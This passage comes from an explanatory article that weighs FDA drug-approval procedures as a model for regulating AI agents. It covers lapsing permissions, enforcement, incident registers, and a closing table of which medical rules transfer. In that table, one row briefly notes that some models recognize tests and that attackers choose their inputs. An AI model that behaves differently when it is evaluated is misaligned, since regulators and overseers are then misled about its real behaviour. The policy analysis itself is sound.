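A regulator could also approve products faster and ask for more evidence later, but research on drugs cited by Carpenter makes this look risky. Companies had promised 85 further studies of drugs that FDA approved in 2008. Five years later they had completed 26 and submitted another eight for review. For drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than 70% of such commitments were late by the end of 2020. A drug is still the same product after five years, but an agent's developer could finish its study long after the approved version was no longer in use. That strengthens the case for permissions that lapse if the promised evidence doesn't arrive.

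Frequent releases would help a regulator in one way. Carpenter notes that drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a very profitable company has good reason to behave well in front of the agency that will judge its next drug. An AI developer would need its next approval within months, so if it hid a serious failure in March, it might face the same officials in May.

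### What Carpenter and Ezell would keep

Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval regulation. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the problems. In his draft, Carpenter names two main obstacles. A regulator may be unable to enforce testing requirements and limits on release, and nobody has established indicators of catastrophic risk that a regulator could count the way doctors count cases of liver damage.

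He suggests that governments could start with lighter measures, such as a register of advanced models and a system for reporting incidents. Governments would learn what evidence these measures produce, how much each additional question costs companies, and how often developers ignore the rules. The violations they discovered would give at least a minimum for that rate. He expects such policies to be easier to reverse than drug regulation because companies, laboratories and professions haven't yet organized around them.

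Enforcement would be easier if only a few companies could afford to build advanced models. Regulators might be able to identify them by their spending and energy use, and rivals could monitor one another. Carpenter acknowledges that cheap adaptation of existing models would make both methods less effective.

The worst harms from AI may be hard to recover from, so learning by trial and error is reasonable for agents that process invoices but not for a model that could help someone release a biological weapon.

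The FDA's procedures may transfer to agents even where its tests don't. Libertarian groups opposed an FDA for AI when the idea came up in 2023. More recently, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has criticized the White House for restricting frontier models without the safeguards of an established process. It argues that a vetting system set up by Congress would have to publish its reasoning and let companies appeal. A regulator of agents can do both, even if agents have little in common with drugs.

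| Medical rule | Does it transfer to agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the finished product, not the model inside it | Transferable | The risk depends on the instructions, tools and limits around the model |
| Hold one sponsor answerable for each product | Transferable | Whoever connects the tools and agents can take this role |
| Let inspectors read the company's records | Transferable | Agents can log every action, which gives inspectors more to check |
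| Publish reasons and allow appeals | Transferable | Neither depends on the kind of product |
| Decide legal treatment by intended use | Transferable with changes | A general agent has no fixed purpose, so its tools and data have to count too |
| Require permission before sale | Transferable with changes | This suits agents with a defined job and countable failures, but a regulator can't review every use of a general agent |
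| Weigh benefits against risks | Transferable with changes | The regulator has to include outsiders, who may get only the harm |
| Compare performance with patient outcomes or a standard of care | Transferable with changes | Many tasks have neither, but a regulator can still test for harm |
| Test before release | Transferable with changes | Passing is only a minimum, because attackers choose their inputs and some models recognize tests |
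| Approve future changes in advance | Transferable with changes | Plans have to cover new models, tools and permissions |
| Report malfunctions | Transferable with changes | Reports have to cover financial losses, data breaches and harm to outsiders |
| Clear a product because it resembles an older one | Not transferable | Agents with the same purpose can have different tools and fail in different ways |
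| Exempt advice because a licensed professional will review it | Not transferable to the general public | Most users have no license and may be unable to judge the advice |
| Give permission with no end date | Not transferable | The model, its tools and the attacks on it can all change within months |
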